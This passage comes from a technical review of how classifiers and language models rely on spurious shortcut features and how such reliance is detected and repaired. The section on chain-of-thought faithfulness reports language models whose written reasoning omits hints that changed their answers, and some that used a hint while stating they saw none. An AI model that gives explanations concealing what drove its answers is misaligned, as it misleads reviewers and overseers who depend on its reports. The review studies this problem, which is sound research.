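| X-rays, image cue | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At the 10% threshold, the method flagged every image cue and 73.8% of the text cues without a false alarm. These are among the best results in any of the planted-cue experiments, but the samples were tiny. The researchers began with 15 cases per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, then dropped cue cases in which they could not verify that the model had followed the cue. The percentages for the digits are consistent with about 12 image cases and 14 text cases, each scored three times. With no false alarms in 15 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, and with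 none in 10 cases, it could be as high as 26%.

The edits helped more with locating the cue than with detecting it. InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates image, text and interaction effects, distinguished cases with and without a cue almost as well. Its AUC was 0.985 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays, compared with 0.987 and 1.000 for the new method. But InterSHAP doesn't show where in the image the cue is. The edits overlapped closely with the planted marks, scoring 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match. The best scores among the other methods were 0.56 and 0.15.

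The method also depends on the cue being rare. The reference populations contained 200 digits and 100 X-rays, with only four examples of each kind of cue, so a case with a cue had few similar neighbours. If a tag were as common as the one on the horse pictures, a random reference population of 200 would contain about 40 tagged cases. A new tagged case could then have 25 close neighbours among them and look typical. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may go undetected and that legitimate cases can look unusual.

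## Shortcuts in text classifiers and language models

The features of a text are its tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input. Many of the earlier checks also work on text, but words are harder to edit than the columns of a table.

A score for each word can't fully describe what a model uses, because word order also affects meaning, as in "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor". Deleting words to test a model can also give misleading results. If a reviewer deletes "not" from "the scan does not show pneumonia", the correct label changes. If they delete "show", the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Deleting any one word also changes very little when the cue runs through the whole text, like a formal style or the language it is written in.

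### Guessing the label from half of the input

Researchers can avoid editing words by removing a whole part of the input that the task requires, as Jouaiti and Ma did when they cut the speech out of their recordings. Researchers used this test on natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Without the premise, a model should not be able to do better than guessing.

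For SNLI and MultiNLI, two large datasets for this task, paid crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise they were shown. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

| Test set | Always guessing the commonest label | Hypothesis alone |
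|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The crowd workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. The workers often wrote contradictions using words such as "nobody", "never" or "nothing". For neutral hypotheses they added a purpose or a detail, and for entailed ones they replaced a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions for SNLI, whose sample entailment described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs. Hypothesis length was another clue, since half of the neutral hypotheses in SNLI had nine words or more, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

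Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models separately on the "easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and the "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best model, DIIN, was 86.5% accurate on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

The gap only partly supports this conclusion. The hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard example wrong by definition, so a model that decided the same way would score close to zero on them. DIIN must therefore have used the premise for many of them. Some of the easy examples may also be easy for a good reason, since an animal really is present whenever a dog is. As with the silent recordings, the test proves that the data contain a cue but does not measure how much a model trained on the full input uses it.

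Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues found hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. *IndoNLI* (2021) reports a hypothesis-only test on its own Indonesian dataset. The best model scored about 60% on hypotheses by lay writers and up to 14% lower on hypotheses by experts. The paper cautions that the expert examples may contain different cues, which the models could not have learned because the training data had no expert examples.

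### Test sentences on which word overlap fails

A hypothesis-only test can't detect a cue that depends on both sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies one such cue, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words are in the premise. But it will then get the same hypothesis wrong when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

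The researchers tested three versions of this rule. For each version, the table shows a case in which it fails and the numbers of MultiNLI training examples that support and contradict it. Each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

| Rule: the hypothesis follows if... | Case in which the rule fails | Support | Contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| all its words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
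| it is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

A model that follows these rules makes few mistakes in training. It could account for 133 of the 261 contradicting examples with another shortcut, because in those examples only the premise contains a negation.

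McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 10,000 examples for each rule. Each rule gives the right answer for only half of its examples. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a network first trained on a large amount of general text and then on a particular task. BERT was about 84% accurate on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the rule was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%.

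BERT did somewhat better than the others on some kinds of sentence. It was right for 39% of the examples like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which doesn't entail "The actor saw the doctor". But when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", BERT's accuracy was 0%.

People also found the HANS sentences harder than those in MultiNLI. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' one-sided errors. The models could also have learned the task better, since most of them did very well on HANS after the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data.

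HANS is a sensitivity test in which the output should change. Swapping two nouns reverses the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer has missed the difference. HANS gives stronger evidence about the models than the hypothesis-only test because the researchers tested the trained models themselves. But they had to think of the rules first, and attribution would have been little help in finding them. Every word in "The lawyer called the judge" is legitimate, so no word would look suspicious in a heatmap.

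### Planting shortcut words

When the cue is a word, attribution should be able to find it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested this with planted cues, much as other researchers did with tags and stripes in images. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Insert new nonsense words into copies of some training texts and set the labels according to the shortcut. These copies make the training set 20% larger. Also create test texts that all contain the shortcut.
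3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same type on the original data.
4. Check that the first model is close to 100% accurate on the test texts with the shortcut, and that the second only guesses.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the words of these texts.
6. Measure how many of the planted words are at the top of the ranking.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used three types of shortcut: a single word, a word that counts only if another particular word is also in the text, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. A blog post with the same title, by two of the researchers (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), gives an example of the ordered pair using the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea", but with "zeroa" alone the review keeps its positive label.

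The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, on short and long film reviews. Each cell gives the results for the single word, the word in context and the ordered pair, in that order.

| Method | BERT, short | BERT, long | LSTM, short | LSTM, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
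| Gradient length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.71 / 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

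The best method depends on the model and the shortcut. Gradient length was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of the planted words in the two-word shortcuts. In short reviews, the best method for the LSTM was Integrated Gradients when the shortcut was a word in context and gradient × input when it was an ordered pair. A method that finds single-word shortcuts can still miss two-word ones, so a reviewer who tested only single-word shortcuts would trust it too much.

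The results also depend on small settings. A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is a list too, and the data scientist has to reduce it to one score. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gave the excellent results for BERT. Averaging the numbers, which lets positive and negative values cancel, found only 34% to 46% of the planted words. Integrated Gradients on BERT scored 0.71 on the ordered pair in short reviews when its baseline was the token that stands for a masked word, but 0.14 when it was the token that fills empty space.

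Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. Gradient length has no sign, so it can't show which label a word supports. The results come from one trained model per condition, and the planted words predicted the label perfectly, as many planted cues in images do. A team with a different type of model would have to repeat the protocol.

### Looking for shortcut words nobody has named

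Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to find real shortcut words automatically. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a negative film review as positive because the review mentions Spielberg.

The method first ranks words by attention, the weight that BERT gives each word when it combines the text into a summary for classification. It then compares rankings between datasets. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. But a word can also matter in only one dataset for a good reason, as "delicious" does in restaurant reviews. The last step therefore replaces each remaining word with similar ones, such as "Spielberg" with other directors' names. If accuracy changes a lot, the method treats the word as a shortcut.

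The words that the method found and human annotators confirmed include "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart" in reviews of kitchen products. However, some replacements make the sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. Changing "bread" to "loaf" reversed one prediction, but the edited sentence was about keeping "loaf I made fresh", so the model may have reacted to the bad grammar. In another example, the method replaced "iPhone" with "ipod", which is a different product.

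### Which of two features a classifier learns

A classifier may rely on the language of a text, which no word swap can test. Suppose all the code in a training set has Spanish comments and all the prose is in English. A classifier meant to separate code from prose could learn to separate Spanish from English instead. To find out, a reviewer has to test the missing combinations, Spanish prose and code with English comments, just as they would look at patients whose scanner tag and clinical sign disagree.

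Researchers ran this test on 663 pairs of features with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model that they fine-tuned, meaning that they trained it further on the classification task. The 37 features included the language, the presence of code, a formal style and whether the text contained a lie. For each pair, the researchers measured how strongly the classifier followed feature A rather than feature B on the missing combinations, in log-odds. They found that one number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most of the results:

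preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one a classifier will favour and by how much. For example, if the language has a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, a classifier trained on both together should favour the language by 3 units of log-odds. For pairs not used to calculate the strengths, they predicted the favoured feature 92.4% of the time.

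Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A developer who trains a lie detector on data where lies also differ in style may therefore get a style detector. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually made the classifier rely on it more. These results are preliminary. A language model wrote most of the passages, which may have made some features more obvious than in ordinary text.

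### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Language models that write answers can also rely on the wrong parts of a question. To test this, a reviewer needs to change an irrelevant detail, but it is hard to guarantee that a detail in ordinary text is irrelevant. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) used physics problems because software can check that a detail doesn't affect the answer.

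One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. The answer is 36 joules whatever the area. The researchers wrote four versions, with areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, answered all four correctly, but it gave the correct answer almost three times as much probability when the area was 10 m² as when it was 80 m².

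The benchmark contains 155 such groups of four questions. The score for each group is the largest fall in the log-probability of the correct answer *y*:

S = max over versions j of [ log p(y | first version) − log p(y | version j) ]

Mishra and colleagues counted a model as sensitive if S was at least 0.5, meaning the probability fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Of the 140 groups in the main test, Qwen was sensitive on 70 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, but both were sensitive on only 25. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers that nearly matched the answer. For example, when the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton metres and the question mentioned another torque of 6.9, S was 10.03.

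These figures measure confidence, so they don't mean that the models got half of the problems wrong. Taking the largest of three changes also makes it easier for small, random-looking fluctuations to pass the threshold. Qwen was sensitive in all five groups to edits that restated a quantity in other units. It may have been more likely to answer in the new units, which would lower the probability of the original wording even if the model didn't rely on anything irrelevant.

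### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The hint test checks whether this text is an accurate account of what the model relied on.

The researcher asks a model a set of questions, then asks them again with an irrelevant hint added to each, such as a remark suggesting that a particular wrong answer is correct. They count how many answers change to the suggested one and check whether the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers change to the suggested one and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them. The other 150 explanations leave out something that probably affected the answer. Some answers change by chance when a model answers the same question twice, so the researcher should also repeat the questions without the hint. If 40 answers would have changed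 to the suggested one without it, chance could explain at most 40 of the 150 omissions, leaving at least 110 unexplained.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with the foundational demonstration of this effect in modern language models. When they added text that suggested an answer, the models' answers shifted significantly, but the written reasoning never mentioned the added text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the reasoning in these experiments as a rationalisation of answers that came from superficial cues. According to Mishra and colleagues, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites some cases in which such models used a hint but wrote that they saw none.

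Reasoning models may still be more faithful, meaning that their written steps better match the process that produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training, though the test covered only one kind of hint.

The problem also occurs without an artificial hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistent reasoning on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

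*Lie to Me* also describes experiments that edit a model's written reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes or rewording it. These are sensitivity tests with the reasoning as the input. If the answer stays the same after an edit, it may not depend on the written steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites the objection that existing faithfulness tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works internally.

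*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. An explanation could describe steps that led to the answer and still omit one influence on them. But that omission is a problem for a reviewer looking for spurious features. If a model's reasoning about an X-ray never mentions the scanner tag, the reviewer can't conclude that the model ignored it. The reviewer should change the tag and see whether the answer changes. A mention of the tag is also a good reason to run this test.

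### Tracing a wrong answer back to the prompt

Attribution can be applied to these models too, but a long answer doesn't have a single output to explain. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore looked for the first wrong token in an answer and asked why the model preferred it to a better one. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and they explained the difference between two of these:

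Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the better token

When Δ is 1, the model gives the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the better one. The researchers used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to divide Δ among the tokens before the prediction. Tokens with a positive share pushed the model towards the mistake, and those with a negative share pushed it towards the better choice.

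In one case, a user asked Qwen3-0.6B for a travel plan without commas, and the model preferred a comma to the word "and". The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against this choice. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word clearly counted against the comma.

The researchers collected 926 failures on four benchmarks covering instruction following, long tasks with tools, mathematics and programming. They kept only the cases where replacing one token corrected the answer and Δ was greater than 1, which left about 196, or 21%. On three of the benchmarks, the heatmap alone showed a recognisable pattern in most of these cases. In mathematics, a substantial share remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance through the network's layers. One of these was a wrong digit in a calculation, where the prompt contained no misleading word.

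The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens, such as the instruction about commas. Too much weight on irrelevant tokens, which is closer to relying on a spurious feature, was also frequent in programming and the long tasks. But the researchers already knew which token was wrong when they identified these patterns in the heatmaps, and unlike Bastings and colleagues, they had no planted cue to check against. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was usually enough to reverse the model's preference, which is direct evidence that those tokens mattered.

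All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, making them far smaller than leading commercial systems. The method also needs access to a model's internal values, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's website. Because the researchers started from wrong answers, their results don't show how well the method would expose a cue that leads a model to correct answers.

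## Removing a spurious feature and checking the result

When a check shows that a model relies on a spurious feature, the obvious fix is to delete the feature and retrain the model. Whether this helps depends on where people will use the model and what else in the data carries the same information.

### Deleting a column

In the scanner example, deleting the tag lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% at the training hospital and raises it from 50% to 80% at the second. If a fraction *q* of the tags agrees with the diagnosis where the model will be used, the original model's accuracy is *q*, because its decisions always follow the tag. The pruned model's accuracy is 0.8 for any *q*, so pruning raises accuracy when *q* is below 0.8. If one model serves both hospitals, pruning raises overall accuracy when more than a quarter of the patients come from the second.

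The threshold is slightly lower if the hospital cares about the predicted probabilities. The original model's average log-loss is 0.095*q* + 1.665(1 − *q*), and the pruned model's is 0.500, so pruning improves log-loss only when *q* is below 0.74. When *q* is between 0.74 and 0.80, the pruned model makes more correct decisions, but the original has the better log-loss.

Removing the tag does not help if a copy of it remains, because the retrained model puts all of the tag's weight on the copy, and accuracy at the second hospital stays at 50%.

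An imperfect proxy can be more misleading. Suppose the image resolution matches the tag for 95% of patients and has no other connection with the diagnosis. It then agrees with the diagnosis for 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of them, which is more than the sign's 80%, so the retrained model relies on the resolution. Accuracy at the second hospital is still 50%, but held-out accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, which a developer might take as a sign that the repair worked. The retrained model will rely on any such proxy that matches the tag for more than 87.5% of patients. The developer can look for proxies by training a model to predict the deleted tag from the remaining columns.

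### Accuracy by group

Overall held-out accuracy is the wrong test of a repair, because the held-out data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. In the scanner example, overall accuracy falls by ten points when the developer fixes the model. Measuring accuracy separately for patients whose tag agrees with the diagnosis and patients whose tag conflicts with it leads to a very different assessment of the repair.

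| Held-out patients | Share | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag agrees with the diagnosis | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Tag conflicts with the diagnosis | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| All | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Average of the two groups | – | 50% | 80% |

The developer can also use the group figures to estimate accuracy elsewhere:

accuracy = *q* × accuracy where the tag agrees + (1 − *q*) × accuracy where it conflicts

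This assumes that the model does equally well within each group at the new hospital.

Researchers usually divide the test data into four groups, one for each combination of label and cue, and report the average and the lowest of the four accuracies. For example, Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals with different staining colours, and chose the images so that the colour matched the label 98% of the time. The network was 99% accurate on validation data with the same pattern, but on test data with groups of equal size, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in its worst group.

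To calculate these figures, someone has to record whether each case contains the cue, and there must be enough conflicting cases to estimate accuracy reliably. A random held-out set of 200 patients from the scanner example would contain about 20 conflicting cases. If the model got 16 of those right, its true accuracy in that group could easily be from about 60% to 95%.

### How removal can reduce accuracy

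In the scanner example, removing the tag lowers accuracy at the training hospital because the clinical sign is an imperfect guide to the diagnosis. Removal can also lower accuracy if it damages legitimate features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that accuracy can fall even when the legitimate features predict the label perfectly and removal leaves them intact.

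They studied linear regression without noise. The legitimate features *z* determine both the outcome, y = θ·z, and the spurious feature, s = β·z, so *s* adds no information. Because there are fewer training cases than features, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the algorithm returns the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s is 1 and y is 2. Without s, the algorithm gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which reduces the sum of the squared weights from 4 to 2. Because s contains αz₂, this model in effect gives z₂ a weight of α, even though z₂ never varied in the training data. The correct weight is 2, so α is a better estimate than 0, and using s reduces the error, whenever α is between 0 and 4.

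The guess can be good for one group and bad for another. Suppose that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and that only z₁ is nonzero in the training case. With *s*, the model gets the weight of z₂ exactly right but gives z₃ a weight of −2, which is wrong by 4. Without *s*, both weights are zero, so each is wrong by 2. Removing *s* therefore harms groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃. (A sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the result follows from the paper's own numbers.)

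The general condition compares two weights. Let Π be the projection onto the directions that appear in the training data, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over the group for which the model will be used. The model that keeps *s* gives it the weight

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

while the weight that would minimise the error for the group is

k = βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)θ / βᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β

Removing *s* increases the group's error exactly when *w* and *k* have the same sign and the absolute value of *w* is less than twice that of *k*. In the two-feature example, *w* is 1 and *k* is 2/α, so removing *s* increases the error when α is between 0 and 4.

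A developer can't calculate *k* from the training data because *k* depends on the group and on directions missing from those data. Khani and Liang prove that removing *s* can increase the error even if *s* and *y* depend on entirely different legitimate features, or if the data are balanced so that *s* and *y* are unrelated in both the training and test sets.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. In a second three-feature example, the algorithm gives two spurious features a weight of 2/3 each, and removing one raises the other's weight to 1. Khani and Liang found a similar effect in a network trained on photographs of celebrities, where removing hair colour made the network less robust to whether the person wore earrings.

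They also tested networks that detected toxic comments, handwritten digits, and lipstick in photographs. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, but the effect on individual groups ranged from a gain of 30% to a loss of 7%.

These results are a weaker argument for keeping the scanner tag than they might seem. In the theory, *s* always follows the same formula, so it remains a reliable summary of the legitimate features, but the tag follows no such formula at the second hospital. Khani and Liang also found that changing the spurious feature at test time substantially lowered the accuracy of networks that used it. Their objection matters most when a feature's link with the other inputs will last.

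They also propose avoiding the loss of accuracy by using the model that has the spurious feature to label extra, unlabelled cases, and then training a model without the feature on the enlarged dataset. In their experiments, the new model had about the same average accuracy as the one with the feature, and changing the feature did not affect the new model. But if the feature is already misleading in the unlabelled cases, the new model will learn the first model's mistakes from the labels.

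### Penalising reliance on part of an image

A developer can't delete a cue in an image as if it were a column. One alternative is to mark the irrelevant pixels and penalise the network for responding to them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the network to minimise

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ [ Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ ]² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first sum is the ordinary log-loss over cases *n* and classes *k*. In the middle term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked input *i* as irrelevant for case *n*, and 0 otherwise, so large gradients at the marked inputs increase the loss. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θⱼ. The researchers recommend choosing λ₁ so that the log-loss and the gradient penalty are similar in size.

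If a developer marks the tag in the scanner example, training penalizes the tag's squared gradient, which averages 3.38 per patient in the original model, compared with a log-loss of 0.252. Even with a small λ₁, reducing the tag's weight would therefore lower the total loss.

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients at inputs marked as irrelevant, rather than requiring large gradients at relevant ones, because even an important input can have a tiny gradient when the model is confident. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because people may mark the wrong ones.

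In one test, a network could classify small images by either of two rules, one based on the colours of the corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. The network always learned the corner rule by default, but it switched to the other rule when the corners were marked as irrelevant. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them.

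In a harder experiment, they added a grey square to a random corner of pictures of handwritten digits. Its shade revealed the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. The network was 99.6% accurate on the training data and 55% accurate on the test data. When neither set had squares, test accuracy was 96%. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty overcame this problem.

When nobody knows which inputs to mark, they suggest training a network, marking the inputs with the largest gradients, and training another network that has to avoid those inputs. Repeating this gives a series of models that make similar predictions for different reasons, and an expert can choose among them. On the small images, the first two networks each learned one of the two rules, and the third did no better than guessing.

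A gradient penalty is difficult to apply to a cue that covers the whole image, such as a blur or a colour cast, because the cue is hard to mark. The penalty also restricts only the response to small changes. For a scanner tag with two values, a flexible network could have a gradient of almost zero at each value and still give very different outputs for them.

### Removing a cue's direction inside the network

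Other repairs change the network's internal values, where a colour cast may be easier to isolate than in the pixels. TCAV represents a concept as a direction among these values, and a developer can find a cue's direction similarly, by comparing images with and without the cue. Delzer and Bender compare images from a single class so that the direction doesn't also reflect the difference between sick and healthy patients.

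To project out the cue, the developer inserts an extra step into the network that replaces the internal values *a* with

a − v vᵀ(a − m)

Here *v* is the cue's direction, with length 1, and *m* is the average of the internal values for images without the cue. After the step, every image has the same value along *v*. For example, if *v* = (0, 1) and *m* = (1, 1), the step changes (3, 5) to (3, 1). The later layers then get no information from that direction about whether the cue was present, but they also lose any legitimate information that lies along it.

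Another version trains the network further with a penalty on its sensitivity to *v*, instead of editing the internal values directly. This applies Ross and colleagues' idea to a direction instead of a set of pixels.

### Changing the balance of the training data

A network is less likely to rely on a cue that doesn't predict the label in its training data. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using a dataset with equal numbers from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have learned to detect the legitimate features and that the last layer gives the cue too much weight. In the scanner example, with equal groups, the tag would predict the label correctly only half the time, so its weight would fall to zero. But only 100 of the 1,000 patients have a conflicting tag, so the balanced dataset could contain at most 200 patients.

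Moayeri and colleagues use their spuriosity rankings for a similar repair. They retrain the last layer on the images in which the spurious cues are weakest, and report that this closes the accuracy gap between images with strong and weak cues and lowers validation accuracy only slightly.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, uses all the data but concentrates on the group with the highest loss:

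minimise over the network's weights: the largest, over all groups, of the average loss in that group

In practice, the algorithm updates the network for every group and gives more weight to groups that have had high losses. This can fail if a large network memorises the few conflicting cases, so developers also have to penalise large weights or stop training early.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates the missing cases. Software edits each training image until the network changes its decision. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. In the scanner example, the smallest such edit for every patient reverses only the tag, and a doctor would judge the diagnosis unchanged. Adding one edited copy of each of the 1,000 cases gives 1,000 cases in which the tag agrees with the diagnosis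 and 1,000 in which it conflicts, so using the tag would no longer help the retrained model predict the diagnosis. Last-layer retraining on balanced groups and Group DRO need some conflicting cases, but this method can work even if the original data contain none.

### Comparing the repairs when conflicting cases are scarce

Most tests of these repairs have used datasets with hundreds of conflicting cases. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, published in April 2026, compared five methods with far fewer. They used five image datasets:

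- Squares: whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue;
- Smiling: whether a celebrity is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue;
- Blond: whether a celebrity is blond, with the person's sex as the cue;
- Camelyon17: the tissue images described above, with the hospital's staining colour as the cue;
- Follicles: whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow, with its size as the cue.

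For each of the first four, the researchers made two versions with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had one value of the cue and 98% of the other class had the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two values and 98% of the other class had the same value. The smallest groups therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles is naturally imbalanced, with 1,507 images in total and 117 in its smallest group.

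The table shows the average group accuracy on test images, in percent, when the researchers gave the methods the true group labels. The counterfactual method doesn't use group labels. The last two rows average the results over the nine datasets.

| Dataset | No repair | Counterfactuals | Direction penalty | Projection | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
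| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
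| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean accuracy in the worst group | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that the three methods based on explanation techniques generally beat the other two. The counterfactual method was best on six of the nine datasets and second best on two. It was the only one to make a large difference on Blond, which has the most complex cue. But on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, average accuracy did not change and the worst group's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images and could not find out why.

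The comparison favours the counterfactual method because the researchers replaced the human expert with a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which gave the method information that the others lacked. In practice, an expert would have to judge four edited versions of each training and validation image, or about 4,000 images for most of the datasets. Bender also led the work that introduced the method, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful.

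The conditions were also unusually hard for last-layer retraining. Its inventors recommend using data the network has not seen, but the researchers took the balanced set from the training images to treat all the methods alike. For most datasets, this set had 32 images, and the network often classified all of them correctly already, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On Follicles, the set had 372 images. The network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and average group accuracy rose by ten points after retraining.

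Projection and the direction penalty find the cue's direction from group labels, which someone has to supply, so the advantage of the explanation-based methods is also not evidence that heatmaps help with repairs.

### Group labels from clustered heatmaps

Developers rarely have labels that show which images contain a cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares. On the symmetric version of Smiling, it assigned 30 images to one of the small groups, but only 20% had the right cue label. The researchers got no usable labels for the asymmetric version of Smiling, the symmetric version of Camelyon17 or either version of Blond.

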